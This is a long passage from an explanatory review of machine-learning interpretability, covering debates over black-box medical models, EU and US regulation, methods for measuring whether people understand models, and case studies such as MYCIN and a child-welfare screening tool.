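The claim that transparency is necessary does not require anyone to open the model, because Sokol and Flach's formula allows for transparent insights into a black box. Sokol and Vogt likewise accept that a counterfactual can be true to a model even when a separate program found it by trying different inputs. They are more worried about explanations that come from an imitation of the model, as ProPublica's did.

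### Different readers

Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera, who tested explanations by whether a radiologist could refute them, define intelligibility as a relation between the provider of information, the information itself and the person who receives it. They imagine a car that displays its speed as 212,085 furlongs per fortnight. The figure could be accurate, but few drivers would recognise it as about 79 miles an hour.

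They apply the same idea to information that people give to machines, calling the information intelligible if the machine uses it to improve its performance. In an earlier study of toxicity, researchers gave two learning programs the same background knowledge in increasing amounts. One addition made program A more accurate and program B less accurate, and the next helped B but made no difference to A. Both programs received the same knowledge each time, so the difference must have come from the programs.

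People also want different things from a model. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes a framework by Yishan Zhou and David Danks, who divide people into engineers, users and those whom a system affects. In Mrs Hale's case, the engineers need to know which internal process produced the 35 per cent so that they can improve the model. Her doctor, a user, needs to know what the model can and cannot do, for example whether it works for patients with chronic lung disease. Mrs Hale might want to know what would change the prediction.

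If Zhou and Danks are right, a doctor mainly needs to know a model's limits, so Weld and Bansal's definition fits doctors badly. The part about what-if questions matches what affected people want, and the part about correction matches what engineers want. But these roles overlap more in practice than Zhou and Danks's framework suggests. A doctor who suspects that a breathing rate taken after a walk has inflated the prediction needs to know how the model works to treat her patient.

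*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, whereas an interpretation describes what the output means for someone's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

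Broniatowski's medical example is a model that advises against antibiotics for a patient with a sore throat. The explanation lists the weight of each symptom and adds the weights to get a 5 to 10 per cent probability that the infection is bacterial. The interpretation is that antibiotics will almost certainly not help, may cause side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistance. Broniatowski draws on psychological research suggesting that people prefer to base decisions on the simplest description that still makes a meaningful distinction.

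The more fully developers interpret an output for a doctor, the more of her decision they make in advance. In this example, somebody had to decide that a probability of up to one in ten counts as virtually nil. Broniatowski acknowledges that a doctor whose patient is especially vulnerable to bacteria might consider one in ten high and prescribe the drug. She needs to see the number to make that judgment.

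Expertise also changes how a reader interprets a number. Broniatowski describes a program that sorts online behaviour into malicious and harmless and is right 26.7 per cent of the time. A novice would rank it below a program that is right 52.4 per cent of the time, but a computer scientist would see that reversing all the first program's answers makes it right 73.3 per cent of the time.

Even so, whether an account of a model is accurate does not depend on the reader. ProPublica's readers could understand the claim that COMPAS uses race whether or not it was true. The model's form also limits how short an accurate account can be, whoever reads it. Rudin's argument concerns these two matters, so it holds for every reader. Whether a particular doctor can use an accurate account depends on her training and purpose, so developers cannot find out by inspecting the model.

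### Accuracy without understanding

Some philosophers doubt that intelligibility should be a goal. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has a "black box problem". According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the same title, Krishnan finds it unclear whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the process that led to it or the reasons that would justify it. A person who answered "Why do you think so?" by describing her neurons firing would be giving a cause, not a reason, and a trace through a neural network has the same defect. Krishnan also regards interpretability as a means to ends such as fairness, and recommends pursuing those ends by whatever methods work.

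The philosopher Alex John London makes a related argument about medicine, where he thinks people overestimate how much doctors understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also harmed patients by acting on convincing theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London would treat a model much like a drug, testing it for a specific use and restricting it to that use. He considers a blanket preference for simple models deadly, because a less accurate model can lead to missed diagnoses.

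The usual reply cites the asthma error in the pneumonia model. Developers normally measure accuracy on past records kept out of training. Here those records also included asthmatics who had been treated promptly, so no test on the records could have exposed the danger of rating asthmatics as low-risk. A model that makes this error scores better, and a doctor who corrects it will probably lower the score.

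London thinks instead that the mistake would have been to use the model for a decision nobody had tested it on, so he wants trials that compare a model with normal practice and follow what happens to patients. A trial could reveal the problem, but only by exposing patients to it, and might miss it even then. Suppose the model decides admissions for 1,000 patients, 80 of them asthmatic, and sending the asthmatics home raises their risk of death from 5 to 10 per cent. Four more people would die, but if a hundred deaths are normal for a group of this size, researchers who compare only the totals would probably attribute the difference to chance. In the actual case, researchers found the pattern by reading the rule, before any hospital had acted on it.

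But reading a model has its own weakness, because it relies on what readers already believe. The doctors were right about asthma, but a surgeon who believed in radical mastectomy might have "corrected" a model that had learned that smaller operations work just as well. Experts who read a model tend to miss errors they share with it, but a trial can catch some of those.

Hospitals have to choose between accuracy and readability only where the readable model is less accurate. Rudin considers this rare when the features are meaningful. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results let her team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a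 black box. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and it does not rule out such a problem.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary when little is at stake or when a person can check the result, such as a computer's outline of the chambers of the heart. Srinvasan and colleagues allow an exception for a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease and has been through a clinical trial. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

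Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of "lethal prejudice" by defending the value of interpretability. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to take this into account, since patients gain nothing from an accurate model that their doctors refuse to use. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a practical view, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its original data, or harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together.

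### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have tended to define transparency by what the user can do with it. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering a system's capabilities and limitations, which is close to what Zhou and Danks think users need. The article does not ban black boxes, and a system could presumably meet these requirements even if no doctor could predict how it responds to changes, let alone correct it.

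As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed revising the medical-device rules, which might free medical devices from the high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

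American law uses a similar test to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration regulates as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to doctors is exempt if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so the model that reads Mrs Hale's X-ray could not qualify however clear its explanations were. A company can still sell software whose reasoning doctors cannot review, but the software has to meet the agency's requirements for devices.

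Neither test directly checks whether an explanation is faithful to the model. American credit rules address this more directly. Broniatowski quotes a regulation under which a lender that refuses a loan must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An explanation like ProPublica's, which could name a factor the model never used, would break that rule. Rudin finds no such clarity in the EU's data protection law, which many people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

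Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also proposes a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A hospital could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would gain by using a black box instead of a model its doctors can understand.

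## How intelligibility is measured

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy by running it on past cases. Measuring whether its doctors understand the model is harder, because the result depends on who takes part and what researchers ask them to do. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". For example, a researcher might declare a class of models interpretable, then work on improving their accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim divided tests of interpretability into three levels, according to how closely they resemble real use of the model.

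In an application-grounded test, specialists do their real work. Researchers might give the intensive care model to doctors with and without its curves, and compare their decisions about patients like Mrs Hale. This gives the strongest evidence, but specialists are expensive and have little time. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essentials, such as predicting the output of a model with three made-up features. Researchers can recruit many more people this way and control the difficulty of the task. In a functionally grounded test, which involves no people, researchers compute a property of the model, such as its number of rules, and assume that it tracks how well people understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the assumption holds.

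Results from the cheaper tests are useful only if they carry over to real work. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large grid with real tasks down the side, explanation methods across the top, and people's performance in each cell. Researchers could then look for what similar tasks have in common, such as how long the user has to decide, and predict which method would suit a new task. But each cell requires an experiment in a real workplace. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to check how much human-written explanations would help with the same task.

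### Predicting the model

Weld and Bansal define intelligibility partly by whether a person can predict a model's response, which researchers can test directly. In one such test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a doctor might study the curves of the intensive care model, then read new patients' records and predict for each patient whether the model will put the risk above 30 per cent. Her score is the share of her predictions that match the model's output.

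In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. For Mrs Hale, a correct answer might be a breathing rate below 24. In Weld and Bansal's what-if questions, the person is told the change and has to predict its effect.

These scores are easy to misread. If the model puts 80 per cent of patients below the threshold, someone who always answers "below" will score 80 per cent. A doctor can also predict a good model's answers by judging the patient herself. Suppose she and the model are each right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their answers will match in 82 per cent of cases, even if she never looks at the explanation. Her predictions therefore reveal most about her understanding of the model in the cases it gets wrong, and there may be few of them.

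### Learning from the model

Another approach is to test whether people can do the task better after studying what the model has learned. It goes back to Donald Michie, who proposed three grades of machine learning in the 1980s. A weak system makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong system also outputs what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

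A system that produces a list of rules counts as strong, but showing that it is ultra-strong requires an experiment with people. *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that Michie treated accuracy and comprehensibility as separate measures of performance. Only accuracy was easy to measure, so later definitions of machine learning dropped comprehensibility, and this ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

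Muggleton and colleagues therefore proposed a way to measure comprehensibility. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) set out the definition in their *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*. The comprehensibility of a set of rules P for a group of people S is

C(S, P) = the mean accuracy with which people from S use P to classify new cases, after brief study and without further sight of P

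Muggleton and colleagues also define inspection time, the average time people spend studying the rules before applying them. If two sets of rules lead to the same accuracy, the set that takes people two minutes to learn is presumably easier than one that takes ten.

Weld and Bansal did not say whether looking up an answer counts as knowing it. Under the condition "without further sight", it does not. A player who studied Thompson's table for an hour and then had to put it away would remember almost none of it, so the table would score badly. But this condition makes the test unrealistic for other uses. A doctor who consults a model's curves for every patient does not need to memorise them.

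A high score may also owe nothing to the rules, since people might have done just as well by studying examples. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore subtract what people achieve without the rules:

explanatory effect = accuracy after studying an explanation of the learned rules − accuracy after studying examples alone

Suppose one group of doctors reads a model's rules and correctly classifies 16 of 20 new patients on average, while a similar group sees only past cases and correctly classifies 12. The explanatory effect is the difference in accuracy, 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. If the first group had correctly classified only 10, the effect would have been −0.10, indicating a harmful explanation. Ai and colleagues found harmful explanations when they taught people simple games.

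They suggest two conditions for avoiding this, which together they call a cognitive window. One concerns learning. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible rules, and expect an explanation to do harm if there are too many possibilities for the learner to search. If people can take in at most n rules, the limit is

B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of concepts that rules can mention, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. With four templates, three concepts and two conditions, the limit is 108 for people who can manage one rule and 11,664 for people who can manage two.

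The other condition is that applying the rules must take less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. Otherwise, Ai and colleagues expect no benefit. They estimate the work by counting the symbols a person would have to process. A noughts-and-crosses position counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board. This is a rough guide, because an experienced player may take in several squares at once as a familiar pattern, and would then do less work than a beginner to apply the same rule.

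The explanatory effect has a more serious weakness when the test cases share the faults of the training data. Doctors who learned the asthma rule from the pneumonia model would predict outcomes better for other patients from the same hospitals, so the explanatory effect would be positive even though using the rule to decide admissions would be dangerous.

### Asking people what they think

A much easier method is to ask users whether an explanation was good. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used questionnaire for this. It defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Users rate how much they agree with eight statements, including that the explanation seems complete, has enough detail and helps them judge when to trust the system.

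Hoffman and colleagues chose the statements after consulting 35 people at a meeting of researchers in explainable AI. They asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few volunteers, not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were thin and contained irrelevant details and mistakes, so the test suggests that people notice obvious faults. It does not show whether they can tell a helpful explanation from one that only sounds helpful.

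A companion questionnaire measures trust. One of its statements, listed in *Features of Explainability* (2022), includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which nobody should agree with about a machine-learning model. A doctor who knows exactly when the intensive care model fails should get only a middling score, lower than that of a doctor who believes everything it predicts.

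Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether satisfaction scores can detect an empty explanation. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start drawing a Social Security pension. The best age depends on marital status, expected benefit and lifespan. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct age after each one. A third of them also got explanations of how the correct age depends on the person's circumstances. Another third got what the paper calls placebic explanations, which contained no new information. (An equivalent for Mrs Hale would be that her risk is high because her record matches that of a high-risk patient.) The rest got no explanations. Everyone then did ten more cases without help, for money.

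Participants rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. But on the test, those who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, and earned significantly more than either of the other groups. Empty explanations were no better than none. A study of 63 people might miss a small difference in satisfaction, but a questionnaire that cannot clearly distinguish these two kinds of explanation is a poor measure of what people have learned.

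### When ratings and predictions point the wrong way

Satisfaction and prediction scores can rank explanations incorrectly, which makes them unreliable for choosing between designs. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found such a case in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right about 18 of the meals. Its two kinds of explanation were a set of four photographs of meals it had identified as similar and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

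In the first experiment, 183 online workers predicted the AI's decision, a form of forward simulation. They saw the true fat content as well as the explanation. In the second, 102 different workers made their own decisions about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations of both kinds, 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 had no AI.

People who had to predict the AI's output preferred photographs to lists of ingredients, by 62 per cent to 38, and trusted them more. Their accuracy was 64 per cent with either kind of explanation. In the decision experiment, 63 per cent chose the AI that listed ingredients. The first experiment alone would have led a researcher to recommend the design that users of the real tool liked less.

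The users' preference was no better as a guide. When the AI was right, people made about equally good decisions with either explanation. When the AI was wrong, they still decided correctly 63 per cent of the time with the photographs but only 48 per cent with the ingredients, so they over-relied on the AI more with the explanation they trusted more. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the list of ingredients tiring to check and accepted the recommendation instead. In the prediction experiment, they had to study the explanation as part of the task.

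The prediction experiment also shows how people's own knowledge can distort a score. When the AI's explanation was wrong, people predicted its decision correctly only about 40 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. They had seen the true fat content, and many probably gave the right answer instead of predicting the AI's.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, a common way to study how people use software. Eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction experiment, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations. These studies show that researchers cannot assume a prediction score or a preference will carry over to decisions. They do not show that prediction scores are always misleading, because they tested only lay people on one task about food.

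### Measuring a conversation

The measures so far cover what people do with information from a machine. Specialists also have information that a machine lacks, and Weld and Bansal wanted users to be able to correct a model as well as understand it. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a protocol in which a person and a machine take turns sending each other a prediction and an explanation for the same case. Each compares the other's message with its own prediction and explanation, and attaches a tag to the reply.

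| Tag | When the sender uses it |
|---|---|
| RATIFY | It agrees with both the prediction and the explanation |
| REVISE | It disagrees with one of them and changes its own view |
| REFUTE | It disagrees with one of them and keeps its own view |
| REJECT | It disagrees with both |

Researchers can then classify a session from the tags alone. A session is one-way intelligible for the doctor if her messages include at least one RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if the same is also true of the machine's messages. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) adds two stricter definitions based on Michie's grades. A session is strongly intelligible for the doctor if every message she sends is a RATIFY or REVISE, and ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one of these is a REVISE.

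Suppose a language model reports pneumonia on Mrs Hale's X-ray, citing a cloudy patch in the left lung. Her doctor agrees about the pneumonia but sees the patch in the right lung, so she sends REFUTE. The model corrects its explanation and sends REVISE, and then both send RATIFY. This session is two-way intelligible. It is ultra-strongly intelligible for the model, which revised its explanation and never sent REFUTE. It is not even strongly intelligible for the doctor, because she sent one REFUTE.

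Under the definitions based on tags, a radiologist who refuted ten bad explanations, each for a good reason, would not count as having understood any of them. This is odd, because Baskar and colleagues themselves treat refuting an explanation as a sign of understanding it, along with confirming it and performing better because of it.

Mestha and colleagues tried the protocol with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two kinds of problem, diagnosing chest X-rays and planning how to synthesise drug molecules. There was one condition for X-rays and three for drugs, each with 20 sessions of up to ten messages. (The X-ray counts are medians of five runs.)

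| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays | Drugs | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strongly intelligible for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strongly intelligible for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strongly intelligible for the machine | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Between 85 and 95 per cent of the sessions were two-way intelligible, but this is less impressive than it sounds because no radiologist took part in the X-ray sessions. A fixed database of diagnoses and reports stood in for the human, and a second language model judged whether the machine's explanation agreed with the report. The database's entries could not change, so its score of zero in the third row was certain in advance. It could contribute to a two-way intelligible session only by sending RATIFY, which it did once the machine's answer matched the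 stored one. The 19 sessions show that the machine nearly always reached the stored answer, which was included in the database's messages.

The chemists' zeros are more informative because the chemists could revise their views. In all their strongly intelligible sessions, they agreed with the machine's first proposal, so they had nothing to revise. But the zeros do not prove that the chemists learned nothing, since a single REFUTE rules a session out and the definition would therefore miss a chemist who objected at first and was later persuaded.

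The machine's revisions are closer to what Weld and Bansal meant by control, but they are not the same thing. The language model changed its answer about one X-ray or one molecule, and the test does not show that it would treat the next case differently. A revision also need not be an improvement. In the X-ray sessions, the machine revised its answer only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check, and Mestha and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can then count as having understood a person even if it performs no better. A more direct test of control would be to plant a fault in a model, ask a specialist to remove it, and see how the repaired model handles new patients.

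### Comparing explanations with specialists' reasoning

An explanation can also be compared with what specialists consider relevant, without asking them about each case. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) does this for explanations written by language models. The benchmark covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from the research literature and specialists corrected it, leaving about 90 per cent of the draft unchanged. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are more likely to deteriorate quickly.

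Another language model then scores each explanation:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat each other.
2. It discards claims that have no basis in the patient's data or do not help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to, and gives each group 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none.
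4. Each claim takes the highest score of any group it belongs to, and discarded claims get 0. The final score is the average over all the claims.

If an explanation of a patient's sepsis risk makes five claims that score 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the explanation's score is their average, 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. Havaldar and colleagues tested six leading language models of January 2026 with several styles of prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for recognising emotions in online comments, but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. They found no consistent relation between the scores and the accuracy of the predictions, so a model that gives the right answer may still justify it in a way a doctor would find odd.

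The score averages over the claims an explanation makes, so it does not penalize omissions. An explanation with one excellent claim scores 1. The score therefore cannot detect faults like the one the radiologist complained about, where an explanation ignored a cloudy patch in the upper right lung. It also does not show whether the model relied on the features it cites. A language model could learn to mention age and blood pressure because doctors like to hear about them.

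An explanation that correctly describes a new discovery can also score poorly when it is compared with a list of what experts already believe. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a model "explained" only when an expert accepts it on the basis of both its accuracy and existing knowledge of the field. But they point out that discoveries often come before any theory that could account for them, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion did.

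Havaldar and colleagues checked the scoring by having pairs of trained doctoral students review 35 examples, and the specialists they interviewed largely agreed with the scores. Havaldar and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with high-scoring explanations, and a high score may not mean that they do. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to rate explanations, and the models gave high ratings to explanations that helped human learners no more than studying alone.

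### What an explanation is worth

A hospital that pays for explanations presumably wants better decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure an explanation by how much it improves decisions, after first calculating how much improvement is possible. Their method requires a list of possible actions, the facts that determine which is best, and a score for how good each result is.

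One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy is worth 0, and doing without one is worth 0.5. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else would get an average of 0.4 by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the best she can do is 0.5. Now suppose that half the patients have a suspicious patch on their X-ray. Of these, 70 per cent have the disease, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A perfectly rational doctor would order a biopsy only for patients with a patch, and would average

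0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60

Guo and colleagues call this difference, 0.10, the theoretic value of explanation. It equals R_X − R_∅, where R_X is the best possible average for someone who makes full use of the case information X, and R_∅ is the best possible average without it. They estimated the value at about 0.12 using real hospital records and X-rays.

The theoretic value is the most that a doctor who starts with no information about the case could gain by using the patient's data and the model's prediction perfectly. Despite its name, this value does not depend on the explanation. A program computes the explanation from the data and the prediction, so it cannot contain any information about the patient that those two do not. Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational doctor who has both gains nothing from the explanation. If she has all the model's inputs, she does not need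 the prediction either. Explanations can help real doctors only because doctors cannot extract everything from the data by themselves.

Real doctors already use some of that information. Suppose they average 0.54 without an explanation, and nobody could do better than this from their decisions alone. That leaves 0.06 to gain, which Guo and colleagues call the human-complementary value. Researchers can then give explanations to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. If those doctors average 0.57 and the rest still average 0.54, the behavioural value of the explanation is 0.03, half of the possible gain. The behavioural value is negative if doctors do worse with the explanation than without it.

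Comparing results with a ceiling is useful because an experiment can disappoint for two reasons. The explanation may be bad, or the doctors may already have been doing nearly as well as the data allow. Guo and colleagues suggest first testing people without explanations to find out whether they have room to improve.

The result depends heavily on the numbers researchers assign to each outcome. If skipping a biopsy were worth 0.75 instead of 0.5, a rational doctor would never order one, even for patients with a suspicious patch, and the theoretic value would fall from 0.10 to zero. Guo and colleagues chose 0.5 only for illustration, and recommend checking a range of values when the right one is unclear. The ceiling may also be too low if doctors know something that is not in the data, such as Mrs Hale's walk just before the nurse counted her breaths. Researchers can check for this by testing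 whether adding the doctors' own decisions to the data makes better decisions possible.

A better decision does not prove that anyone understood the model, since people can just copy its advice. The table below shows which possible benefits each measure captures.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Correct predictions of the model's output | Prediction |
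| Counterfactual simulation and what-if questions | Correct answers about how changes to the input affect the output | Prediction |
| Comprehensibility | Accuracy on new cases after brief study of the rules | Learning, mixed with what people could have worked out anyway |
| Explanatory effect | That accuracy minus the accuracy after studying examples alone | Learning |
| Satisfaction and trust questionnaires | Agreement with statements about the explanation or the system | Satisfaction |
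| Two-way protocol | Tags for agreement, revision and objection | Control, but only over the answer to one case |
| Agreement with specialists' criteria | Share of an explanation's claims that match the criteria | None of the five directly |
| Behavioural value | Change in the quality of people's decisions when they get the explanation | Better decisions |

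## Case studies and interviews: the expert knowledge that model outputs leave out

Most of the measures above test something researchers chose in advance, such as whether a doctor can predict a model's output. Case studies and interviews let specialists describe what they lacked, which can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. These studies usually cover one workplace or a few dozen people, so they give little idea of how common a problem is.

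### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

One of the most thorough case studies concerns MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to diagnose serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Its developers wrote physicians' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules, which anyone could print in English, rather than having the program learn from data. A doctor who wondered why a question had appeared could type "WHY" to see the rule that would use the answer, and type it again to see what that rule was for.

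MYCIN's rules seemed suitable for teaching medical students because they came from experts and were easy to read. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes building a tutoring program, GUIDON, around them. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student, and he re-examined the rules to find out what they lacked.

His main example is Rule 543, which applies when four conditions hold:

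1. The patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.
2. The evidence is only circumstantial, because no laboratory test has identified the organism.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is taking corticosteroids.

The rule then gives E. coli a weight of 0.4 and Klebsiella a weight of 0.2, and lists Pseudomonas as another possible cause. Clancey explains that these weights, which look like probabilities, generally combine how likely an organism is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment. A student cannot tell from the 0.4 whether E. coli is common in these patients or just dangerous to miss.

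A student who has read the rule may still wonder what steroids have to do with these bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Clancey calls this kind of reason support knowledge, and MYCIN had no record of it.

The rules also lacked what he calls structural knowledge, or how the concepts fit together. The three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of meningitis. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that make a patient susceptible to them. Another rule lists the same three bacteria for patients with a low white blood cell count, for the same reason, but nothing in MYCIN connects the two rules. MYCIN did not even contain an explicit statement that E. coli is a bacterium.

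Strategic knowledge, the plan behind the order of the questions, was also missing. In one consultation the questions moved from surgery to crowded housing, alcoholism and burns. A student would find no reasoning behind this order, because MYCIN tried the rules by number and the one about alcoholism happened to be number 535. In other places the order did follow a plan. Rule 543, for example, works from the general to the specific by checking for meningitis before checking whether the infection is bacterial. MYCIN could not explain that order either, because the plan existed only in the arrangement of the rule's conditions.

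These omissions matter most when a case is unusual. MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can tell when to break the rule, for example if an infection might kill the child and discoloured teeth are the lesser harm. Nothing in the rule itself indicates when a doctor should break it. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls puzzling over this rule soon after he joined the project, because he knew what the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

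Writing the reasons down is hard, partly because an explanation has no natural place to stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already know, such as that nobody wants black teeth. He wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules about bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the throat to the lungs, and that they have less resistance to infection. Readers still had to know that the bacterium in question normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it reaches the brain through the blood.

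When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey concludes that experienced doctors skip the intermediate steps because these rarely change from one patient to the next. Students need those steps to remember a rule and to make sense of new ones. Rebuilding MYCIN with the missing knowledge, as a program called NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules.

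Clancey studied one system from the inside and did not compare students with and without the missing knowledge. Anyone can read the rules and see that they omit the reasons. Students would plausibly have learned more with the reasons, but his study does not establish this. Ten years later, Clancey had come to think that a system is not a "glass box" in itself, because its clarity depends on how its design relates to a community's practices. With hindsight, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find patients in the clinic for whom it failed and explain why.

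MYCIN's developers could at least question the people who had written its rules. A rule that an algorithm finds in data has no author, so experts can only compare it with what they already know. *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) addressed how to make such rules comprehensible. In 2001 the same researchers asked medical experts how willing they would be to use learned rules in practice, including rules for dementia screening. The researchers had constrained some of the rules so that each condition could count only in the direction that medical knowledge suggests. For example, a patient's failure to recall the date could count towards dementia but never against it. The experts were on average more willing to use these rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. Two rules of equal length can differ greatly in whether an expert will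 accept them, though researchers often treat a short rule as an easy one.

Experts may be willing to use a rule that is wrong. Doctors recognized the danger of the asthma rule because of their prior knowledge, but such knowledge can also lead experts to reject a true discovery.

### Features that specialists do not recognise

Researchers have since interviewed many specialists who work with machine-learning models and found gaps much like MYCIN's. These concern the vocabulary of an explanation, the causes behind a prediction, the context of a case, the skill experts gain through practice, the action to take and the scope of the system.

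Vocabulary was the main problem for child-welfare screeners, who decide within minutes whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with this decision. The model scores each case from 1 to 20 by how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. It is a linear regression, which many researchers consider readable, but it has 461 features. Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 screeners and supervisors for a year and built a tool that lists how much each feature raised or lowered the score. Thirteen screeners then tried the tool.

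One screener saw a large bar indicating that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the risk, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. The bar may have described the model correctly. Records without birth dates may differ from others in some way the model learned, much as asthmatics differed from other pneumonia patients in the care they received. But a screener cannot work out what that difference is from the words "missing date of birth" alone.

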